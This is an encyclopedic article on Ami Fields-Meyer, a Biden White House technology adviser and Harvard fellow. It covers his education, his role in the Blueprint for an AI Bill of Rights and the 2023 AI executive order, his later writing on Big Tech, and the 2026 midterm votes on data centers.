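# Ami Fields-Meyer: White House technology adviser, Harvard fellow and author

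## Education, early work and White House posts

Ami Fields-Meyer is an American political strategist and writer who worked on technology policy in President Joe Biden's White House from 2021 to 2024. He worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, and then joined the staff of Vice President Kamala Harris. He was later a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. In June 2026, he and the journalist Julia Angwin published *On Courage*, a book about dissent under political repression.

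His career matters to US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because of the people he worked for. At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), he was chief of staff to Alondra Nelson, the sociologist behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document of October 2022 on the protections people should have from automated systems. He then worked for Vice President Kamala Harris, who played a large part in launching President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In July 2024, while Harris was running for president, Axios included him in *Harris tech advisers to watch* (2024), a list of people who might shape her technology policy in office. Axios credited him with a key role in AI policy, including on civil liberties, deepfakes and consumer protection.

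Most public information about the posts Fields-Meyer has held comes from speaker and author biographies, which people usually write about themselves. One official staff list, a few news reports and his former boss's recollections are better evidence for his titles and dates.

### Emory College, 2012 to 2016

Fields-Meyer, a Los Angeles native, arrived at Emory University in Atlanta in 2012 expecting to major in political science and make a career in politics. Emory's history department later wrote in a short notice about his graduation that he had meant to run for office. A class on the history of inequality in the United States changed his plan, and he majored in history with a minor in African-American studies. In Emory's *Emory College class orator draws on experience uniting students across differences* (2016), he said that students learn history to get ideas for making the world more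 just.

He also took the Georgia Civil Rights Cold Cases course, in which students investigate unpunished racist killings from the civil rights era. Hank Klibanoff, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, taught it with the historian Brett Gadsden, who became a mentor to Fields-Meyer and covered his drafts in red ink. Klibanoff remembered a rather quiet student whose ideas stayed with people. Gadsden thought his challenge was to bring his writing up to the level of his intellectual ambitions, and admired his efforts to connect past and present. Both professors were speaking to their own university's news office about a student it was honoring, so their praise is to be expected. Taking the course does show that he was interested in discrimination and its remedies well before he was involved with technology.

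He and a classmate, Adam Goldstein, founded TableTalk, which arranged conversations between pairs of campus groups that would not otherwise meet. By the spring of 2016, TableTalk was in its third year and had spread to four other universities, and its founders had handed it over to others to run. Emory's president, James Wagner, mentioned it at commencement that year as one of several student initiatives he was proud of.

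Fields-Meyer was the only student speaker at the Emory College diploma ceremony on May 9, 2016. Applicants for class orator submitted a résumé and a draft speech, and five finalists auditioned before a committee of faculty and students. In April, while still revising the speech, he told The Emory Wheel, the student newspaper, that he planned to address racial inequality, inequity surrounding immigration, and hunger and homelessness. He argued that a liberal arts education is practical training for such problems because it teaches people to write precisely and speak persuasively. A reporter for The Emory Wheel (2016) quoted a more general passage from the ceremony, in which he told his classmates that "the business of change deals in the currency of ideas" and that those ideas are the bridge to a fairer world. It is unclear whether all of his planned themes survived the revisions.

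### Coro, early writing and political work

His announced next step was the Coro Fellowship in Public Affairs in New York City. Coro trains people who want to work in public life. Its fellows work full-time for eight to nine months, attending weekly seminars and completing five placements in different sectors of the city, according to Coro New York's *The Fellows Program*. He did take up the fellowship, as a student profile from Pardes, a Jewish studies institute in Jerusalem where he later studied, describes him as a former Coro Fellow. Neither organization dates his fellowship, but it was probably in 2016–17, since he meant to start after graduation. Where he did his placements is not documented.

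One opinion article by Fields-Meyer probably belongs to that year. The Jewish newspaper the Forward published it on January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, according to its *Ami Fields-Meyer* page. In *How Jews Can Help Dismantle White Supremacy In Trump's America*, Fields-Meyer (2017) argued that most American Jews have the advantages of being white but remain a target for white supremacists. He said they should base their politics on being targets and use the freedom that their advantages give them. He criticized Jewish leaders who had celebrated Trump, and attributed their choice to an instinct to survive by partnering with power. He proposed that Jewish day schools require courses on the histories of Black, Latino, Asian-American and other groups, and that adults study the same subjects in synagogues and book clubs, so that Jews would recognize oppression and act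 on it even when others were the targets.

At Pardes he called himself a writer and activist, with articles on race, politics and Jewish community in The Atlantic, the Jewish Journal and the Forward. His Pardes profile does not mention technology.

The record is weakest for the years between Coro and the White House. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Ami Fields-Meyer*, a 2026 speaker biography, describes him as a former speechwriter and a strategist to national civil rights organizations, political candidates and public officials "from Los Angeles City Hall to the West Wing." The Jewish Book Council's *Ami Fields-Meyer* has nearly the same sentence, so the two probably come from a single text and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The wording also doesn't make clear whether he was on the city's payroll or advised someone who was.

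Nelson's account is more useful because she used to be his boss. She wrote in a tribute in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer* (2024) that before he came to technology policy, he had worked in New York and Los Angeles on problems such as homelessness, long-term poverty and the response to COVID-19. The pandemic work can't be earlier than 2020. His available biographies don't give an employer, candidate or date for any of this.

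Nelson thought this background shaped how he saw the new field. She said he had come to regard fair technology policy as part of housing, health and economic policy.

### The two White House offices

OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President. Mulligan (2023), then a senior OSTP official, explained in *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan* that its staff advise the president and senior White House officials on science and technology and coordinate related work across the federal government. OSTP does not regulate companies, so its influence depends on persuading the president's staff and the agencies that do.

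In January 2022 the office had divisions for climate and environment, energy, health and life sciences, technology, policy, and science and society, according to a White House (2022) announcement of new staff. The Science and Society Division was new under Biden, and Nelson led it from the first day of the administration. AI was one of the division's many subjects. Its work also included protecting the integrity of science in government, bringing more people into scientific and technical fields, strengthening the country's research infrastructure, and making sure that all Americans have fair access to the benefits of new technologies, according to the following month's White House (2022) statement on OSTP's leadership.

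The Office of the Vice President is the vice president's own staff. Its policy advisers brief her, prepare her speeches and trips, and represent her views when White House offices negotiate over a decision. Their work depends on which issues the vice president takes up. Harris had taken up AI, and she traveled to Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### Titles and dates

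Fields-Meyer's job title varies with the source:

- "Chief of Staff of the Science and Society Division," on the White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023)
- senior policy adviser to Harris, in Axios in July 2024
- "technology policy advisor" to Harris, on Tech Policy Press' *Ami Fields-Meyer*, a contributor page from 2024
- senior policy adviser to Harris on science and technology, in the words of Stephen Richer, who co-hosts the podcast behind the Ash Center's *How to Be a Dissident in an Age of Fear*
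- "senior policy advisor in the White House" for the whole period from 2021 to 2024, in the guest biography on the same podcast page

Separating the two jobs resolves most of this conflict. Fields-Meyer was chief of staff of a division at OSTP and then a policy adviser to Harris, and Axios confirms that order. "Technology policy advisor" and "senior policy advisor" seem to be different descriptions of the same job, though no staff list from Harris's office is available to confirm the formal title.

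The podcast biography is misleading because it applies the title of his later job to both jobs. He may also have been a senior policy adviser at OSTP at some point, but the October 2023 list doesn't give him that title, though it lists a colleague who ran the staff of the Health Outcomes Division as both chief of staff and senior policy adviser. His author note in *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People* is more precise. It gives 2021 to 2024 as the dates of his White House service as a whole and describes the Harris position as part of that service.

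Fields-Meyer's title, "chief of staff", also sounds more senior than it was, because he held it in one division of OSTP. Several divisions had their own chiefs of staff, while an overall chief of staff, Asad Ramzanali in October 2023, coordinated the director's work with that of the divisions. Fields-Meyer's job was presumably similar on a smaller scale, keeping his division's projects moving and its head informed. For part of his time there, that head, Nelson, was also running all of OSTP, which she did for eight months after its director, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022. She remembered Fields-Meyer as the person still in his office late at night when she thought everyone else on the floor had gone home.

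No source gives the month in 2021 when he started or shows whether chief of staff was his first role. His time under Nelson had ended by February 2023, when she left the government, according to Axios' *OSTP official Alondra Nelson to step down* (2023). Eight months later, OSTP still listed him as the division's chief of staff, with Danny Goroff in Nelson's old position as deputy director for science and society.

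The main uncertainty is when he moved to Harris's office. The October 2023 list names a second chief of staff for the same division, Joseph Waldow, which suggests a handover around autumn 2023. But Fields-Meyer's Tech Policy Press biography, which identifies him only as Harris's adviser, says he led the development of parts of the AI executive order. Biden signed that order on October 30, four weeks after the date of the list. An order of that size takes months to prepare, so either he did much of the work while still at OSTP and the biography combines the two jobs, or he was already working for Harris while formally employed by OSTP. White House offices do lend each other staff, and a loan would also explain why Waldow was in place. Public sources don't establish which explanation is correct.

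If the list reflects where he actually worked, he spent over two years at OSTP and only six or seven months with Harris. His biographies give roughly the opposite impression because they tend to mention Harris rather than OSTP.

Fields-Meyer left the White House in the spring of 2024, according to Axios. By May 13, the Boston Global Forum had posted Nelson's account of his farewell gathering there. Ike Irby, Harris's deputy domestic policy adviser, spoke at the gathering about the effect Fields-Meyer's work would have on AI governance in the United States and abroad.

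The size of that effect is harder to judge. According to the podcast biography, he "led U.S. policy on civil rights, consumer protection, and technology." An adviser at his level can't literally have done that, because cabinet departments and agencies have authority over those fields. The National Fair Housing Alliance's statement that he led policy *initiatives* in these areas is easier to believe and is compatible with the "key role" that Axios reporters described.

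### The Harvard fellowship

After Harris lost the November 2024 election, Fields-Meyer's next documented post was at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, a research group within the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at Harvard Kennedy School. The lab's fellows study how democratic institutions work and how to improve them, and their subjects include campaigns' use of AI. Fields-Meyer went there to develop a technology policy that begins with the needs of ordinary people. His author note calls him a non-resident senior fellow, which normally means that he is affiliated with the lab but has no full-time place on campus.

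The start date is missing here too. Fields-Meyer told the Ash Center's podcast hosts that he and Angwin began calling dissidents after the 2024 election. He said being at the center helped the project start quickly, because exiled activists from Venezuela, Egypt and Russia had been there. That suggests he had joined the center by the early stages of the book, perhaps in the winter of 2024–25.

His senior fellowship at the Ash Center ended in 2026. Biographies that the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Jewish Book Council used around the book's publication on June 30 list him as a current senior fellow. The center's podcast page from later that summer lists him as a former one, and Richer, himself a fellow there, introduced him that way on air. The Ash Center's version is more reliable because it was describing its own fellow, while publicity text often goes out of date uncorrected. He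 had left by late summer, possibly before the book came out.

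## AI rules as civil rights protection, 2021 to 2024

At OSTP and in Harris's office, Fields-Meyer worked on the harm that automated systems were already causing. Officials who took this approach judged AI by its effects on people's jobs, housing, credit, health care and liberty. They wanted the rights that protect people from unfair decisions by landlords, lenders and police officers to apply equally when software makes or helps make the decision.

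Software can discriminate without anyone intending it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for early medical help by predicting their needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally have less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. The blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified "impacts" as well as "different treatment," so a company can't meet the standard just by leaving race out of its data.

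Other people in AI policy worry more about catastrophic risk, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. Harris (2023) tried to address both concerns in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Speaking in London the day before she attended the Bletchley summit, she called the threats of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound. She then asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an older man off his health plan isn't also "existential" for him. She said AI safety had to be defined to cover the full range of risks, from individual harm to threats to humanity.

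Fields-Meyer's public remarks are about present harms. At a Harvard conference in April 2024, he spoke about AI as a form of power, algorithmic discrimination, the conflict between profit and democratic values, and AI's growing importance in politics, according to Boston Global Forum's *Ami Fields-Meyer, former Senior Policy Advisor at The White House* (2024). His later essays discuss workplace surveillance, algorithmic rent increases and social media. Neither the essays nor the forum's summary of the talk mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. He may think those dangers are remote, or he may have left them to others.

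### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Lander and Nelson (2021) publicly launched the project with a Wired op-ed, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. OSTP then spent a year consulting companies, researchers, activists, federal agencies and some high school students, and published the Blueprint on October 4, 2022. It applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, whether or not the system is considered AI.

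Tenant screening, which OSTP lists among the systems it had in mind, illustrates the document's five principles. A landlord might buy a score for each applicant from a screening company, then turn down a woman whose score is low partly because of an eviction suit that a court dismissed.

- **Safe and effective systems:** The company should have tested the score in realistic conditions before selling it, and compared it with how well landlords choose tenants without it. It should also be able to justify each kind of data it uses, including dismissed eviction suits. If the score doesn't work, nobody should use it.
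- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** The company should check whether the score disfavors applicants of a particular race, sex or other protected group, and whether something like a ZIP code is acting as a proxy for race. It should remove the proxy, or at least limit its weight, and choose the model that does the least harm. If a disparity remains, whoever keeps using the score should write down why.
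- **Data privacy:** The company should collect only what it strictly needs. Criminal and financial records call for extra care, because OSTP treats both as sensitive.
- **Notice and explanation:** The applicant should learn in plain language that a score counted against her, who is responsible for it and why it was low. This applies even if the landlord also considered other things.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** She should be able to reach a person who can look at the dismissed suit and reverse the decision, preferably before someone else signs the lease. The correction should also go into the company's system, so that the next landlord doesn't get the same bad score.

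Some of the protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights were already law. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination against renters, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives rejected applicants the right to be told about the screening report and to dispute errors in it. Most of the testing and public reporting was only recommended. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated at the front of the Blueprint that it was non-binding, was not government policy and created no rights enforceable in court.

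Fields-Meyer wrote in a 2026 essay for The Contrarian that he "helped write the AI Bill of Rights." The best evidence for this is the White House's 2022 launch announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which Nelson, Sorelle Friedler and Fields-Meyer wrote that "we led a year-long process to develop this framework." Friedler was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Fields-Meyer signed as chief of staff of the Science and Society Division. The announcement is much stronger evidence than a speaker biography because it is an official document from the day of the launch.

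It is unclear which parts of the 73-page Blueprint Fields-Meyer drafted, if any. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on it at OSTP, said in an interview that "a whole team of us" had drafted it (Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*). Alondra Nelson led the drafting, the public and interagency review, and the adoption of the document, according to *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, a statement from the Center for American Progress, the think tank she later joined. "Helped write" seems a fair description of Fields-Meyer's part.

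### The Biden AI executive order

Civil rights groups wanted the administration to turn the Blueprint into rules. In August 2023, the Center for Democracy and Technology published a letter urging the White House to have agencies write regulations based on the Blueprint (CDT, 2023). Biden had already ordered agencies to root out bias in AI, as Mulligan noted in her October 2023 speech, but the order he signed on October 30 was far broader.

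In the order (White House, *House Document 118-75*), Biden set out eight principles for federal agencies and gave them specific tasks with deadlines. The Labor Department had to write best practices for employers to protect workers from harm by AI. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening systems that may violate fair housing or credit reporting law, as in the rejected applicant's case above. The health department had to consider how to get providers that use AI to comply with discrimination law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, had to set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

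The order also addressed more catastrophic risks by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. But the administration presented the whole order as an outgrowth of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. When the Alliance for Innovative Regulation (2024) asked White House official Elizabeth Kelly where the order came from, she began with the Blueprint.

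Fields-Meyer's Tech Policy Press biography credits him with leading work on the parts of the order meant to protect "vulnerable people from tech harms," while in the Contrarian essay he says only that he "worked with colleagues" to develop the order. Both could be true, since he could have led work on a few provisions of an order that many people wrote. But the biography doesn't specify the provisions, and no official record credits him with particular ones. The essay's more modest account is safer, and it also fits Axios's report that he had a key role in AI policy.

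Nelson's tribute in May 2024, which the Boston Global Forum posted, is the fullest account by a colleague. She attributed his long hours to the urgency he felt about the work and to the "small window of time" that voters had given the administration to improve people's lives. The tribute is good evidence of how hard he worked and how much she valued him, but weaker evidence of what he wrote, because it lists no documents or provisions. She had also left the government eight months before Biden signed the order, so she saw his work at first hand only up to and just after the Blueprint. Irby, his colleague on Harris's staff, was better placed to judge the later work, but Nelson's summary of his farewell speech is only a sentence long.

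Harris's London speech also contains a small clue that Fields-Meyer may have influenced it. The Blueprint's launch announcement, which he had put his name to, described older Americans who lost health benefits because of an algorithm and fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A year later, around the time he advised her, Harris gave the examples of an older man who loses his health plan and a young father in prison because of facial recognition. These cases were well known in AI policy, however, so any of her speechwriters could have picked them up.

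### The $200 million from foundations

In the same speech, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to AI work in the public interest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) put the total at more than $200 million and named the funders:

- Ford Foundation
- MacArthur Foundation
- Packard Foundation
- Open Society Foundations
- Omidyar Network
- Mozilla Foundation
- Kapor Foundation
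- Heising-Simons Foundation
- Democracy Fund
- Wallace Global Fund

They agreed to coordinate new grants around priorities Harris had identified, including protecting democracy and rights, giving workers more power and making AI companies more accountable.

Fields-Meyer "secured" this money, according to his Tech Policy Press biography. The commitments are well documented, but his role in them is unclear. Neither the White House nor the foundations named him, though public announcements rarely credit staff. "Secured" could mean that he persuaded foundations to give, or that he organized an announcement by foundations already willing to give.

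It is also unclear how much of the money was new. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes "ongoing work" that "builds on years of investment." Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported at the time that some of the funders had already begun handing out grants. I read "secured over $200 million" to mean that he helped bring together a coalition with that much to spend, some of which would have gone to similar causes anyway.

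### The unnamed international agreement

The biography also credits Fields-Meyer with helping to negotiate "the first international AI agreement," and he makes the same claim in the Contrarian essay. Neither text names the agreement, and no other source identifies it.

Fields-Meyer could mean any of several agreements. The Bletchley Declaration of November 1, 2023 is an obvious candidate because the press treated it as a first at the time, as in Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*. Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, promised to work together on potentially catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. If he means that agreement, he worked on catastrophic risk at least once. But he could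 also mean an American declaration on the military use of AI, which 31 other nations had endorsed by then, or the first binding AI treaty, which negotiators at the Council of Europe finished in the spring of 2024. No public information connects him with any of these agreements.

### Objections and replies

Many supporters of the Blueprint thought it was too weak. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, and more than 60 other organizations asked the administration to make it binding on federal agencies through OMB. Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told Hendrix that he sympathized with people who were tired of statements of AI principles. He still thought the Blueprint mattered, because it came from the White House and the first Trump administration had done a lot on AI without seriously addressing civil liberties.

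OMB gave a better answer in March 2024, when it issued binding guidance to agencies. The draft that Harris had announced in London proposed making them assess the impact of their AI systems, consult the public and let people appeal harmful decisions. Nelson welcomed the final version as the moment the blueprint became a foundation. I think the guidance answers the objection for the government's own systems. It does little for the rejected tenant, whose landlord is a private business.

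Another problem with extending existing rights is that existing agencies have gaps in their powers. Engler pointed out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool, but not against the company that sells it. Venkatasubramanian replied that the Labor Department can set conditions for federal contractors. This gives the government another way to reach some employers, but not a direct way to reach the seller.

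The exemptions for law enforcement and intelligence agencies are harder to defend. OSTP wrote that the Blueprint does not limit any lawful activity by these agencies, and that police may not always be able to tell people about the systems they use. It argued that courts and civil liberties offices would still oversee the agencies, and that the military and intelligence services had their own AI principles. But wrongful arrest through facial recognition was one of the main examples in the launch announcement, so the Blueprint is weakest on a harm that was used to justify it. Venkatasubramanian himself said that law enforcement was an area that needed much more work, because investigators often use these tools long before a case reaches court, where the rules of evidence would apply.

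Critics objected that such rules would hold back innovation. Venkatasubramanian recalled that some people inside the government asked why the team was being so negative about technology. He compared the protections to safety belts, which let people drive faster by making it safer. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) describes a meeting with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders at which Harris likewise rejected what she called the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

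These replies don't address cost. Testing, independent evaluation and human review all cost money, and a small company may find them much harder to afford than a large one. OSTP said safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, which helps, but it left each industry to work out what that means.

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar and Castro (2024) argued more narrowly in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* that some worries about AI are legitimate, but few of them need AI-specific regulations. The civil rights approach overlaps with this view. Harris stressed in London that consumer and privacy laws already apply to AI companies. Mulligan, by then back at Berkeley, and Bamberger (2025) also favored working through existing institutions over creating a central AI regulator. The two sides mostly disagree about how much companies should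 have to do before anyone shows that their systems have broken the law.

### What survived after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Fields-Meyer wrote in the Contrarian essay that the new administration had "mooted" his and his colleagues' efforts, and that they had lacked a public mandate anyway. "Mooted" is accurate for the order but slightly too strong for their other efforts.

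The Blueprint was never legally binding, and states and companies can still borrow from it. Agencies had also made rules under laws that Congress passed, and those rules outlasted the order. Prabhakar, Biden's last OSTP director, listed several in January 2025. Lenders had to explain a denial of credit even when an algorithm made the decision, most health care providers that use AI had to look for discrimination in their tools and reduce it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had banned the impersonation of businesses and government, including with AI. A new administration can weaken such rules or stop enforcing them, so they may have little effect in practice.

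OMB replaced its 2024 guidance in April 2025. The new version still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, assess their effects and offer people a way to appeal, so part of the Blueprint's approach remained under another name. But that month Trump also told agencies to make enforcement of all disparate-impact rules a low priority. This removed much of the federal pressure to fix cases like the health care algorithm, where nobody meant to discriminate.

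States were the main alternative. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It hadn't yet taken effect when Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In the order, he singled out the Colorado law and warned that it might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs," and the FTC to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides such laws.

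In *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, Frazier (2025) called this reasoning a distortion. She works for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which campaigns for rules of this kind. The Colorado law requires reasonable care, disclosure and a chance to appeal to a human, and she wrote that nothing in it makes a company change an output. She also argued that "truthful" is the wrong word for a prediction. If a score rates a tenant as likely to default, nobody can know whether it was right until the tenant defaults or keeps paying. But anyone can check today whether similar applicants from different groups get different scores.

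Frazier is right that a risk score isn't a fact that a law could force someone to falsify. But Trump's complaint has some merit. A company that fears liability for disparate impact may well change its model to narrow the gap between groups, as the Blueprint advised, and the new model could be less accurate. Such a change could also improve accuracy. Researchers reduced the bias in the health care algorithm by having it predict illness instead of cost, and illness was closer to what doctors wanted to know.

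## Technology policy that starts from ordinary people

After working at the White House on what the government should do about harmful technology, Fields-Meyer turned at Harvard to how the public might come to demand government action.

### The research agenda

Fields-Meyer began his plan for the fellowship, *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People*, by arguing that technology companies use "well-financed political machinery" to set the terms of debate, so American policy often follows their norms and their account of events. American consumers, workers and communities, whom he calls "ordinary people," live with the results but have much less say.

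By mid-July 2026, AI-focused super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had put $43.3 million into that year's congressional races, according to OpenSecrets data reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026). But such spending doesn't always work. Pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, got almost nothing in return, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Companies may have more influence where voters pay little attention, such as in negotiations over the wording of a bill.

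Fields-Meyer set himself four questions, which in plainer words are:

- What would US technology policy look like if it began with the needs of ordinary people?
- Which flagship policies would give them back the power to decide what role technology plays in society?
- Which big ideas would make these issues feel urgent to them?
- How can advocates root the debate in people's needs and let them set its terms?

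Half of this work is persuasion. He also planned to look for messages that connect technology to causes people already organize around, such as health care and worker rights. That is slightly at odds with starting from people's needs, because a researcher who wants to create urgency has already decided what people ought to worry about. He would probably reply that people can't object to a system they don't know exists, and he did write that Americans have large gaps in their understanding of how technology shapes their lives. The interviews and workshops he planned could have tested this, provided participants were free to say that technology was not a high priority for them.

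He wanted policy to steer technology toward three goals. *Agency* covers civil and human rights, along with more "power, voice, and choice" for ordinary people. *Economic security* covers affordability, worker power and resilience. *Opportunity* means that individuals, communities, small businesses and new founders can compete, and that powerful technologies are used to solve ordinary people's problems.

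One of his examples is landlords who use algorithms to raise rents. A pricing program takes in rents and vacancies from many buildings and recommends a rent for each empty apartment. Normally a renter can avoid a high rent by going to a competing landlord. But if competing landlords follow the same program, and it draws on private data from each of them, they can keep rents high without speaking to each other. The Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known seller of such software, on roughly this theory in August 2024.

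Economic security is the most obvious goal here, and it might require a ban on pooling competitors' private data. Agency would also require that renters know software recommended the price, can choose among landlords who set prices independently, and have a say in whether their city allows the software. Opportunity is harder to apply. A new software company might want the same data as the market leader, and a small landlord with no analysts may depend on the program more than a corporate one does. A ban would then help tenants at the expense of a small business. Fields-Meyer's definitions include both among the people he wants to help, but he doesn't explain how to choose between them.

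The plan is undated, but he wrote it as a current fellow and described the work as still to come, so it probably dates from early in the fellowship, in late 2024 or 2025. Public sources don't record any resulting workshop or paper, or any talk about the plan. The National Fair Housing Alliance listed him as an event speaker in 2026 but didn't give his topic. The closest thing to a result is an August 2026 essay that reuses the plan's list of harms almost word for word.

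### His other articles on technology

He had written about AI politics once before, in a July 2024 op-ed with his former boss, *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (Nelson and Fields-Meyer, 2024). It defended Biden's AI executive order against Trump's promise to repeal it. It summed up the Republican position as "You're on your own" and listed people it would abandon, including patients who lose health benefits because of an AI system and workers whose employers monitor them with automated tools. The op-ed appeared the day after Biden left the presidential race and reads like a campaign document. It also briefly mentions the worry that AI tools could help someone engineer dangerous biological materials.

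Technology is a small part of his published writing. The National Fair Housing Alliance's biography lists The Atlantic and Foreign Policy among his outlets, and democracy and public policy as his subjects. No technology article by him is known in either magazine or in The New York Times. His Substack newsletter, You Are Here, had 14 issues when Reletter's *You Are Here by Ami Fields-Meyer* listed it. The three latest were about his book and two podcast appearances on politics.

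### Memo to Democrats

In August 2026, less than three months before the midterm elections, he published the essay *Memo to Democrats* in The Contrarian. He argued that Biden's advisers had a policy project but no political one, because the public didn't yet know enough about AI to give them a mandate. He thought anger at data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services, had now created that mandate. In his view, Democrats had wasted a similar opening after the 2008 financial crisis. He wanted them to go beyond data centers this time and unite around a broad program against the power of Big Tech, made up of proposals a president could announce in a State of the Union address.

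His account of the Biden years is more credible for being self-critical. Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and there is little sign that this cost Trump votes. But even strong public support might not have saved the order, since any president can revoke a predecessor's orders. Support would have helped more in Congress, which could have passed a law that was harder to undo.

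The claim that the public knew too little is weaker. In their 2024 op-ed, Nelson and Fields-Meyer themselves wrote that "Americans want government leadership on AI," citing an analysis of opinion research. By May 2025, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). Many people therefore seem to have favored regulation but cared more about other things. If they already agree and vote on the price of groceries, teaching them about AI won't win many votes.

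Data centers gave people a reason to care. Public opinion of them went from cautious optimism to outright opposition, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In a February Marquette Law School poll, 70% of Wisconsin residents and 85% of the state's Democrats agreed that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, according to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*.

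Fields-Meyer pointed to Democrats who had already taken up the issue. Sherrod Brown was calling his opponent in Ohio the "face of data centers," and James Talarico wanted to end Texas's tax breaks for them. Representative Ro Khanna of California had just introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights," which would let communities refuse new centers and would set federal rules on electricity prices and clean energy.

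### The data center votes of November 3, 2026

The midterms tested the essay sooner than most political arguments get tested. Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the measures by type:

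| Outcome | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine (3) |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois (2) |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
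| Defeated rezonings and other steps toward building | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Defeated a review requirement for new developments | 1 | North Dakota |

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters across the 40 measures rejected data center development. Mahoney also writes that, outside North Dakota, voters either banned construction or stopped all planned facilities. This overstates the results, because nine of the measures were non-binding and several others only added conditions.

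When residents vote on data centers, they nearly always choose limits. They did so in Kansas and Florida as well as in California, and in six local votes earlier in the year.

But the places that voted aren't a representative sample of the country. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, and four of those concerned separate pieces of land in the town of Wilmington. Citizens started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes were in places where people were already angry enough to collect signatures.

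The measures were also narrow. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Someone can vote against a huge building that may raise her electricity bill without having an opinion about the company behind it. None of the 41 measures addressed the other problems on Fields-Meyer's list, such as employers tracking workers or social media companies selling young people's data.

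Exit polls are better evidence for a national mandate. Hendrix (2026) reported in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. CBS found that substantial majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their own community, and that these opponents leaned toward Democratic candidates. But a voter can have several major factors, and Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and measures. Newton thought that prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption had all hurt Republicans, and that discontent over Big Tech was another strong force.

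Opposition to data centers came from both parties, too. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a moratorium on new ones, according to Reason (2026). So did his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, whom Fields-Meyer had praised for it. Michigan voters who wanted a moratorium could therefore have picked either man, so a vote for one of them is weak evidence of support for a wider program against Big Tech.

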